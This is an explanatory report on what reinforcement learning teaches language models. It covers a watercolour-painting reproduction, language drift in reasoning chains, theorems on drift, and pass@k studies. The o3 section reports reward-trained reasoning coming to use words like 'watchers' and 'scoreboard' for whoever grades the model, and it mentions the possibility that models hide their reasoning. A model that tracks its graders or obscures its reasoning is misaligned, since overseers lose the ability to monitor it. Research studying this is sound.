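Narreddi did not release the trained model or the code. In September, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described a reproduction in *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026). Everything from the reproduction is public, including every painting from the three main training runs.

The reproduction kept Narreddi's four-part reward. Two parts had a weight of 0.05 each. One checked that the program ran, put paint on the canvas and didn't cheat, for example by writing text in the picture. The other covered the program's length. HPSv3, a reward model trained on many people's choices between pictures, had a weight of 0.30. The judge model had a weight of 0.60. It compared each painting with each of four references twice, once in each order, and its score was the share of these eight comparisons that the painting won. If a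 painting won five of them and HPSv3 gave it 0.7, the judge would add 0.375 to its reward and HPSv3 would add 0.21.

The prompt allowed Qwen to use only 10 of the 47 methods, or commands, in the p5.brush library. These 10 let it paint filled shapes and control their colour, texture and bleeding edges. It could not use the commands for lines, hatching or custom brushes.

The reference pool had 178 paintings, all by other language models. Four open-weight models each wrote programs based on photographs of hibiscuses and revised them over three rounds, with written criticism from a vision model. One person then rated the results "love" or "okay". For each comparison set, the judge drew half its references from the "love" paintings and half from the "okay" ones, so that a weak model could sometimes win. Qwen never saw the references or its own paintings, and learned only from the scores.

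Hugging Face trained three versions with different weights for the two models. The arrows in this table run from the average over the first third of training to the average over the last third. Paint coverage measures how much of the canvas is painted.

| Run | Judge weight | HPSv3 weight | Steps | Average reward | Comparisons won | Paint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hps-only | 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 → 0.71 | Not used | 0.11 → 0.14 |
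| judge-led | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 → 0.72 | 36% → 70% | 0.11 → 0.23 |
| hps-led | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 43% → 83% | 0.13 → 0.30 |

The average rewards can't be compared between rows, because each run used a different mixture.

### Selection and change

In the hps-only run, the median painting's reward in each step rose by 0.155, but the best painting's reward rose by only 0.034. About three quarters of the improvement in the average came from bad paintings becoming rarer. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*, the published description of this model, reports that the number of paintings scoring below 0.3 fell from 33 to 11 over the run, and it attributes an even larger share of the improvement to avoiding failures. Training mostly selected the kind of painting that Qwen could already make on a good attempt.

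In the two runs with a judge, fewer failures still helped, but improvement among the good paintings accounted for 0.12 of the 0.27 rise in the judge-led run and 0.16 of the 0.24 rise in the hps-led run. The best painting in each step also improved, and paint coverage roughly doubled. Hugging Face's explanation is that HPSv3 stopped rewarding extra pigment once a picture had petals, a centre and a stem, whereas with the judge a good painting could still lose to a better reference.

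The difference could also come from the length of training. The hps-only run stopped at 60 steps, when its reward was rising faster than average, while the other two ran for 110. Comparing all three at step 60, or extending the hps-only run to 110 steps, would show how much of the difference came from the judge.

A higher average best score does not prove that Qwen learned to make something it could not make before. Each step produced eight paintings. If 10% of Qwen's original paintings were excellent, a group of eight would contain at least one excellent painting 57% of the time. If training raised the share to 50%, nearly every group would contain one, and the average best score would rise even if the excellent paintings were no different.

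Qwen's results before training also suggest that the gap was small, because paintings that could compete with the references were already common. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led* reports that, before training, Qwen won about 32% of its comparisons with the reference pool in a test of 40 paintings. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-led* reports 29% in a second test of the same model.

The runs were also very short. With eight paintings per step, 110 steps produce only 880 paintings, so a one-in-a-million style would almost certainly not have appeared. Training could still have combined common features, such as larger shapes and stronger colour, in an unusual way. To test this, someone could sample another 880 paintings from the original Qwen and look for any with as much paint as the final ones. This would take nearly as long as the original run, about 35 hours, because most of each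 run was spent on rendering.

### Where the watercolour look came from

Much of the look came from the p5.brush library. Its programmer, Alejandro Campos Uribe, had already programmed how pigment bleeds past the edge of a shape and how paper texture shows through. When Qwen writes `brush.fillBleed(0.25)`, it sets how far the paint runs, and p5.brush renders the effect, so even a painting from the first step of training has bleeding pigment and visible paper texture.

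Restricting the programs to ten commands kept other looks out. When Hugging Face tried allowing additional commands, more programs crashed and the watercolour look broke down. Adding an instruction to the prompt to paint each petal two or three times, with a smaller and more opaque layer inside the first, made Qwen's pictures much more colourful, and neither this change nor the additional commands involved reinforcement learning.

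The reference pool consisted of 178 pictures by four models, so the target was one that other models had already reached. Two of the four were also Qwen models, and they made 57 of the pictures. The judge also had written instructions to consider bleeds, translucent washes and soft edges, so it could have favoured a watercolour look even with a different pool. The two influences are hard to separate without changing the pool while keeping the instructions the same.

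The results are also hard to attribute to the judge's weight. The judge had half as much weight in the hps-led mixture as in the judge-led one, but the hps-led model won more comparisons, 83% against 70%. HPSv3 may reward some of the same qualities as the judge, or the difference may be due to chance. Hugging Face says the three mixtures produced three styles, including a soft, wet-on-wet look in the hps-led run. That conclusion is premature because each mixture was run only once, and Mellor and colleagues' networks developed different styles under identical conditions.

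Before reinforcement learning, Qwen could already write JavaScript and had learned roughly what a hibiscus looks like. It had probably seen very little p5.brush code, because few people have published any, and it tended to invent commands when the prompt included a long manual. But watercolours of flowers are common, and Qwen could already turn what it had learned about them into shapes. Some of its habits persisted after training. The prompt asked for 15 to 30 filled shapes, but paintings averaged between 7 and 9, and the number of shapes had almost no relation to the reward.

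Hugging Face also points out that the largest models can already write code for watercolours from a prompt alone, so the training taught a smaller model to do this in a way that suited one person's taste. The website *fablepaint* shows pictures that Anthropic's Claude made by writing its own paint programs, studying references, keeping notes and revising its work after criticising it. Claude arrived at a style based on interwar Japanese colour woodblock prints and applied it to night scenes of the Pacific Northwest. In Boden's terms this is a combination, and Claude reached it without any reward training for the purpose.

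Within each of the three training runs, the paintings grew more alike, until the median ones looked like versions of the same flower. Hugging Face attributes this to a pool with only one subject. The prompt also asked for a peach hibiscus every time, so some sameness was inevitable. Because the runs used no other subject, they can't show whether Qwen learned a style it could apply to a street scene, for example, or only a reliable way to paint one flower.

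## New words and usages in models' reasoning

In the watercolour runs, nearly all of the reward depended on the finished picture, so Qwen's code could change in any way that kept the pictures good. The reasoning of models that solve mathematics and programming problems can change in a similar way. These models write a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of words long, and in the most common kind of training a program checks only the answer. Over a long run, the chain of thought can pick up odd vocabulary, switch between languages or become hard for people to follow. Researchers call this language drift. It is one of the better candidates for a verbal style that nobody showed the model, although much of it has a source in human writing.

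### Why the wording is free to change

Let $x$ be a problem, $z$ a chain of thought and $y$ the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the model's average reward on the problem is its chance of reaching that answer:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

The sum covers every possible chain of thought, so "Half of 40 is 20, and 5 more makes 25" and "ray half 20, +5, 25 ok" have the same value if both lead the model to the right answer every time. The factor $\pi(y\mid x,z)$ sets the only limit on the wording, because the model still has to get from the text to the answer, though no other reader does.

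This explains why the wording can change, but not why it would. An odd word may spread because it helps, or by luck, since GRPO also reinforces words that merely happen to appear beside good reasoning. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares the second case to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. In a comment on the post, the researcher Bronson Schoen quotes Meta's report on its Code World Model, a language model for programming. Meta found that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later if some of it happens to succeed and training reinforces it.

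### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

Guo and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but not for how it reasoned. The preprint of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pre-training data.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model that also mixed languages, the reward kept the language stable during training, whereas the mixing grew steadily worse without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

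In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to find when in training language mixing starts. They gave 500 mathematics problems, in Chinese and in English, to several generations of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The models almost never switched languages on the English problems. The table shows the results for the Chinese problems.

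| Model | Training after the base model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 10.9% | 0.21 |
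| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards, readable examples and a language-consistency reward | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards causes the language mixing. The Qwen figures fit this, but R1-Zero did not mix more than R1, as it should have if they are right, since R1 was rewarded for staying in one language. They suggest their sampling method may be why. They always took the most likely next token, so a switch with a 20% chance at some point would never have appeared. They found better evidence in a smaller model, which they examined at several points during reward training. It mixed languages more as training went on, and within a group of rollouts the mixed ones were correct more often, so GRPO reinforced them.

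The Qwen base model already mixed languages in about one problem in seven, and bilingual people do it too. Many of the switches had an obvious use. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview would write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. The English word takes one token and has one mathematical meaning, while the Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous. Even in this model, only 4.3% of the tokens were in the other language.

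### o3's vocabulary

The reasoning of o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, is much stranger. It is full of words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", often in places where an English speaker would not put them. 1a3orn reproduces a passage that uses "vantage" as a verb: "they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim". Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, compared o3's reasoning with web text from around 2017 and found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the reasoning. The odd words were more frequent on difficult science questions than on tests for deception, so they were not simply a reaction to the deception tests.

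These are existing English words, so counting how often they appear can show a habit but not a new meaning. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported a change in meaning after examining versions of o3 from different points in its reward training, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be observing or grading the model, rather than to anything in the task. The researchers had to read a great many transcripts to notice this, because each word looks normal in its sentence.

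Linguists would recognise this kind of change, in which a general word acquires a specialised sense within a group. Some of these senses may not be new. A commenter on 1a3orn's post objects that "watchers" is ordinary religious language for beings that observe people's thoughts, and the model may well have learned that use in pre-training. "Aggregator" has no such obvious precedent, though only a search of the training data could rule one out. Either way, a few specialised terms are jargon within English, not a separate language.

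### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out to prove that training on verifiable rewards permits drift without limit. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They imagine a fixed distribution $P$ of what people would write, covering both the reasoning and the answer. The drift of a model $\pi$ is the average, over prompts, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

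$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\log\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right].$$

This formula averages over what people write, unlike the KL penalty in GRPO, which averages over what the model writes. The formula gives a large value when people often write something that the model almost never writes.

They represent a reward-training run as any series of models $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ in which the average reward never falls. For any starting model, they prove that

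$$\sup \text{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty,$$

where the supremum, $\sup$, is taken over all such runs. In other words, for any amount of drift, some run exceeds it without losing reward. The proof picks the chain of thought that people are least likely to write and follows it with the best answer. It then mixes this single output into the starting model in ever larger proportions. The reward never falls, while the probability of everything else people might write shrinks towards zero and the logarithm grows without limit.

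Supervised fine-tuning behaves differently. Here the run is a series of models whose fit to a fixed set of examples never gets worse. Sullivan and Koller prove that some finite number $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\sup \text{LD}(\pi_n)\le\gamma<\infty.$$

The proof assumes that the examples' distribution gives some probability to everything, so a model that dropped human phrasings altogether would also drop phrasings found in the examples, which would worsen the fit.

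Their last theorem concerns the price of preventing drift. Let $R(\pi)$ be the average reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ on drift there is a looser limit $\delta>\epsilon$ such that

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)>\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}R(\pi).$$

A perfect model would always give the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so it would assign zero probability to some things people write, and its drift would be infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model allowed under $\epsilon$ always raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed the drift limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't hold drift to a fixed level without also limiting performance.

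### What the definition counts as drift

The theorems are correct for this definition, but the definition doesn't separate a new way of writing from a narrower one. Suppose people explain a certain problem in 100 equally common phrasings. One model uses one of these phrasings 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other 99. Its drift is about 4.5, although everything it writes is ordinary English. Another model writes 99% of its explanations in an invented language and splits the rest equally among the 100 phrasings. Its drift is about 4.6. If the English-speaking model uses the other 99 phrasings combined only once in a million outputs, its drift rises to 13.6, about three times that of the model with the invented language. Mode collapse would then count as a greater departure from human language than an invented language.

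Drift also depends on the model's answers. Suppose a model reasons exactly as people do but gives a wrong answer once in a million attempts, on a problem that people get wrong 10% of the time. Its drift is about 1.1, and it approaches infinity as the errors disappear. The theorem about the downside of preventing drift therefore holds even if the model never changes its wording. Sullivan and Koller recognise this and argue that it still counts as drift, because if a model gives a correct answer after reasoning that people would follow with a wrong one, the meaning of the reasoning has changed. That may be true in some cases, but a model can also improve without any word changing its meaning, by choosing the sound explanations that some people already write.

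Their account of reward training also leaves out the KL penalty. For a single prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, putting the optimum $q^*$ under that penalty into their definition gives

$$\text{LD}(q^*)=\text{LD}(p_0)+\log Z-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{P}[R]}{\beta}\le\text{LD}(p_0)+\frac{1}{\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the base model and $\mathbb{E}_P[R]$ is the average reward that human outputs would earn. A penalty therefore does put a ceiling on drift at the optimum. With a coefficient of 0.1, drift can rise by at most 10. With the 0.001 that Guo and colleagues used, it can rise by as much as 1,000, which is hardly a restriction.

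### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Reward training could permit drift without causing it. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning something new. Training only has to make the base model's existing reasoning more common if the model can already do a task, but searching for a way to do an unfamiliar task may also change the model's language.

The researchers tested this with three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. For each model, they did five training runs with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, and five with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. To measure how readable the resulting chains of thought were, they cut each one off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and had other models guess the answer without seeing the problem. In one test, three small chat models did the guessing.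 In another, it was done by models from the other training runs of the same base model.

The last two columns of this table give the difference between reward training and supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy. A negative number means readers had more trouble with the reward-trained model.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference for chat-model readers | Difference for readers from other runs |
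|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The first accuracy column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer in the output was right. After answering, the base models went on to invent further problems. About two thirds of Qwen's gain under the official scoring, which counted only the last answer, came from learning to stop. The task was familiar to Qwen, and its reasoning stayed as readable as after supervised fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning was harder to follow. Their reasoning from one run was also harder for models from other runs to read, which suggests that it had changed differently in each run, much as Mellor and colleagues' painting networks developed different styles under the same conditions.

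The pattern fits the hypothesis, but three models and one dataset are not much evidence. Qwen differs from the others in its pre-training data, size and familiarity with the task. The comparison is also between two kinds of trained model, not between a trained model and the same model before training. Supervised fine-tuning taught Llama to write like the people who wrote the solutions, so the gap could have opened because that model became clearer while the reward-trained one did not change. Llama and Gemma also both solved a few problems before training, so the task was not out of reach for them.

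The sample outputs are more informative about style. After reward training, Llama wrote most of its steps in one form, as in "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8." It used the same form in problems about sheep, jewels and sausages, so the habit holds across subjects, as a style should. The form sometimes distorted the meaning. In a problem about a $100 visit to a dog groomer, the model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the right answer. This stiff, repetitive English is very different from o3's use of "vantage". Sullivan and Koller present these examples as anecdotes and don't measure how common the pattern was.

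### Whether the odd words do any work

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning. The model might be developing a better language, repeating useless habits that once accompanied success, or writing filler to get unstuck. It might also be hiding its reasoning, drifting at random, or showing the effects of conflicting tendencies within it. Several causes can operate at once, but some would have different effects if someone removed the odd words. Removing a useful language should hurt performance a lot, while removing a useless habit should hurt it little or not at all. If the words are filler that clears the model's context, deleting them might hurt performance, while replacing them with other filler would not.

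In one such test, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English when it answered problems in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on 500 mathematics problems but rose on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm, and using it to control the switches raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. Mixing languages therefore sometimes helps, but the model also switches when it would do better not to.

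In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) removed text that people could not follow. Sullivan and Koller report that this considerably reduced performance and infer that the text was meaningful to the model. Jose was more cautious in a comment on 1a3orn's post before the paper appeared, favouring a version of the useless-habit explanation in which the words are not part of the argument but still help a little, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. Jose also pointed out that deletion puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. If it has always written "overshadow" at a certain point, it may do worse without the word even if the word never meant anything.

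Removing the habit during training avoids this problem, because the model has time to adjust. DeepSeek did this for language mixing when it tested a language-consistency reward, and the model lost almost no performance. That is reasonable evidence that the model didn't need to mix languages, and it weakens Sullivan and Koller's use of the same result to argue that preventing drift harms performance. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the equivalent test on o3's vocabulary.

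Reading the text won't settle the matter either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of reasoning affects the result and tests whether the important steps can be identified from their wording. Identifying them this way worked reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones. A step that looks sensible may contribute nothing, and by the same logic a step full of "illusions" may affect the result.

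1a3orn suggests looking at word frequencies, because in every human language a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern called Zipf's law. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in reserved tokens with no prior meaning. An initial stage taught the model to use the tokens. Reinforcement learning then made one token far more common than the others, and the final frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law. This is the clearest case of a reasoning vocabulary that cannot have come from the pre-training text, although the researchers supplied the tokens and required the model to use them. The frequencies alone are weak evidence of a language, because random typing on a keyboard with a space bar produces a similar pattern.

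Some wording that looks new in models' reasoning is imitated from human writing. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning, sometimes drops verbs and abbreviates names. This looks like an efficient new code, but the abbreviations can use more tokens than the full names. The model shortens "Dog", which is one token, to "Dg", which is two, and one passage took 92 tokens when it would have taken 89 with the names written out. Its occasional Chinese includes a mistake that people make when they type phonetically and pick the wrong character with the same sound. The model doesn't type, so it must have learned this error from people's hurried notes.

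### Faulty hosting and later training

Some of the best-known illegible text may not result from training. R1's weights are public, so many companies run it on their own servers, and a badly configured server can garble a model's output. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspected that this had happened to Jose's R1 samples, and repeated the test with a different host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. In both tests, R1 attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and another language model scored how illegible its reasoning was.

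The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28. In Jose's original data, 20% of the samples scored 7 or more, whereas none of the new ones scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% with the new host. If the gibberish had been an advanced form of reasoning, the readable version should have done worse. Of the 60 least legible samples in the original data, 42 ended in wrong answers.

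Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still defends the idea that models get some use out of illegible text. The new test doesn't contradict that idea, because it compares garbled reasoning with readable reasoning, not with reasoning that has the garbled part removed. Jose also thinks, though not confidently, that the results for Qwen's models depend less on the host. The objection doesn't apply to R1-Zero, because DeepSeek observed the language mixing in its own model.

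The objection about o3 concerns OpenAI's safety training, which followed the main reward training and included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought. Schoen compared o3's reasoning before and after the safety training and found that long runs of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", were much more common afterwards. The most extreme examples of o3's style therefore seem to come mainly from imitation, not reward. This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's limit on supervised fine-tuning, which is finite but can be very high if the examples are strange. Schoen's finding is also a good reason not to treat supervised fine-tuning as a cure for drift.

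This objection does not apply to the changed meaning of "watchers" and "scoreboard", because OpenAI measured it before the safety training. These words are the best evidence among o3's oddities that reward training alone can change how a model uses language.

### Why some models stay readable

Most other reasoning models, including some more capable than o3, write in much more ordinary English, so good reasoning doesn't require o3's vocabulary. Schoen thinks that meanings drift by default when only answers are rewarded, and that readable models are readable because their developers trained them to be. R1 is a clear case, since its developers trained it on readable examples and rewarded language consistency.

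According to nostalgebraist, a model that already reasons in clear English when reward training begins may simply continue to do so. Anthropic's Claude models are uncertain evidence for this. Anthropic said that it no longer directly rewarded readable reasoning from Claude 4.5 onwards. But those models had first learned from the reasoning of earlier ones, and some of their reasoning had accidentally reached the system that assigned rewards, either of which could have kept it readable.

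The two explanations are hard to test from outside the companies that train the models. Most companies don't disclose what pressure they put on a model's reasoning, or whether they trained it on the reasoning of an earlier model. They publish few unedited transcripts, and those tend to be selected. An experiment could help separate the effect of the starting point from that of the reward by training two copies of one base model with the same reward, after first training only one of them on examples of readable reasoning.

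There is also no clear trend over time. Apollo Research found that non-Latin scripts made up 0.016% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.012% in a version of GPT-5.2 and 0.55% in GPT-5.3-Codex. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they became more frequent when the reasoning fell into repetitive loops.

A model whose reasoning is readable may still use words in new ways when it writes to users. Sullivan and Koller describe "Claudish", a nickname for the way Claude models write to their users. One example is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which a program for translating Claudish turns into "Only owners can merge." Programmers already use "gated" and "land" in roughly these senses. The sentence is hard to read because the jargon is so dense, and the style is recognisable enough that people have named it.

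## Whether the base model could have done it anyway

A model that starts using "watchers" in a new sense has changed how it writes, but it may still solve only the problems its base model could solve with more attempts. Researchers can check this by sampling the base model many times on each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. The results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though several groups have disputed this.

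### The pass@k test

The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With a large $k$, it is a practical way to estimate a model's accessible support. Making only $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include a correct one. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible selections, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong answers, so

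$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the experiment were repeated many times. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, is too low on average.

Suppose a base model and its trained version each make 512 attempts at two problems:

| Model | Correct on problem A | Correct on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
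|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51 | 5 | 5.5% | 98.5% |
| Trained | 461 | 0 | 45.0% | 50.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model is about eight times as likely to succeed as the base model. With 256 attempts, both models almost certainly solve problem A. The base model also has a 96.9% chance of solving problem B, because a random half of its attempts would rarely miss all five correct ones. The trained model has become reliable on problem A but no longer solves problem B.

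### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, along with versions of each trained with GRPO using a reward for correct answers. They added two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems containing pictures. The largest $k$ was usually 128 for the easier mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 for the harder ones.

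The trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. The programming results followed the same pattern, which matters because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

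Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several points. They used Omni-MATH, a collection of competition math problems, for training and for one of the tests. The other test, MATH500, has 500 problems from a different collection.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
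| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After step 150, further training raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. But Yue and colleagues overstate their case when they say that base models consistently win on every benchmark at large $k$. On MATH500, all six training algorithms they compared produced models that solved one to six more of the 500 problems than the base model did at $k=256$.

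Differences this small may be chance. Yue and colleagues set $n$ equal to the largest $k$, so at that $k$ the formula only records whether any attempt succeeded. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems, one lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the model it started from had not solved, while the starting model solved 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model solved 29 problems that it had previously got wrong when always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling, the base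 model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems at large $k$. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In Flow-GRPO, by contrast, the penalty preserved variety in the pictures.

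### Whether the solutions were already likely

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity, which for a solution of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gives to token number $t$, given the problem and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means the base model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every point.

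Yue and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems with both the base model and the trained model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about the same as on the more predictable of its own solutions. They conclude that the trained model's ways of reasoning were all present in the base model.

Two problems are too few to support that conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide a rare choice. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.2. Adding one choice that the base model gave a one-in-a-million probability, such as starting with a wrong answer, would raise the perplexity only to about 1.22. The solution would still look ordinary by this measure, although the base model would almost never start that way.

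### Learning from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues found a different pattern with distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns from another model's solutions. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. The distilled model stayed well ahead of the base model at every $k$, so it solved problems that the base model did not.

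This fits the experiment in which Ren and colleagues taught an image model styles from a few paintings. Examples can supply what a model's own rollouts lack. But R1 was itself trained partly with reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so the comparison doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning helped produce the patterns the smaller model copied.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, it scored 55.2%, below both the fine-tuned model (66.9%) and the original model (63.2%).

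### ProRL's longer training

Perhaps the models that Yue and colleagues tested had not trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of problems. NVIDIA developed a training recipe called ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") to address this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a version that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Training used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

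Several settings encouraged exploration. The sampling temperature was 1.2, the KL penalty was only 0.0001, and the clipping limit allowed larger increases in probability than decreases. Training ran in eight stages, and the developers sometimes replaced the reference model with the latest trained one when progress stopped or scores fell. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from correct formatting, since the original model often put its answer in the wrong marker.

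These figures don't show whether the original model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested this on 3,404 questions, allowing up to 8,192 attempts at each. The second released version of the model solved 48 questions that the original had not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Some of these changes would have happened by chance. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it in that many attempts, and an equal chance that only the original does. Chance alone should therefore produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why there were so many more losses.

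Wu and colleagues' puzzle tests show both results. On a hard task of colouring the points of a network, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles with one attempt, compared with 12% for the original model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved them all. On three other tasks, including a larger network-colouring task, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown. They suggest that training may have made the model better at combining steps it could already sometimes do, or at putting answers in the required format. The first would be close to what Li and Liu call creation, while the second would be much less interesting. Longer training can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks, but in this case it narrowed that range overall.

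### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability by counting lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example from the 2024 AIME, a problem about every rhombus with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its centre at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, but still got the correct answer, 480.

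To exclude such cases, they count an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. If $d$ of $n$ attempts meet this standard, the stricter score is

$$\text{CoT-pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

"CoT" stands for chain of thought. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a small DeepSeek model to check each one three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it, at values of $k$ up to 1,024.

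The base model caught up as before on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter count the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every $k$. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

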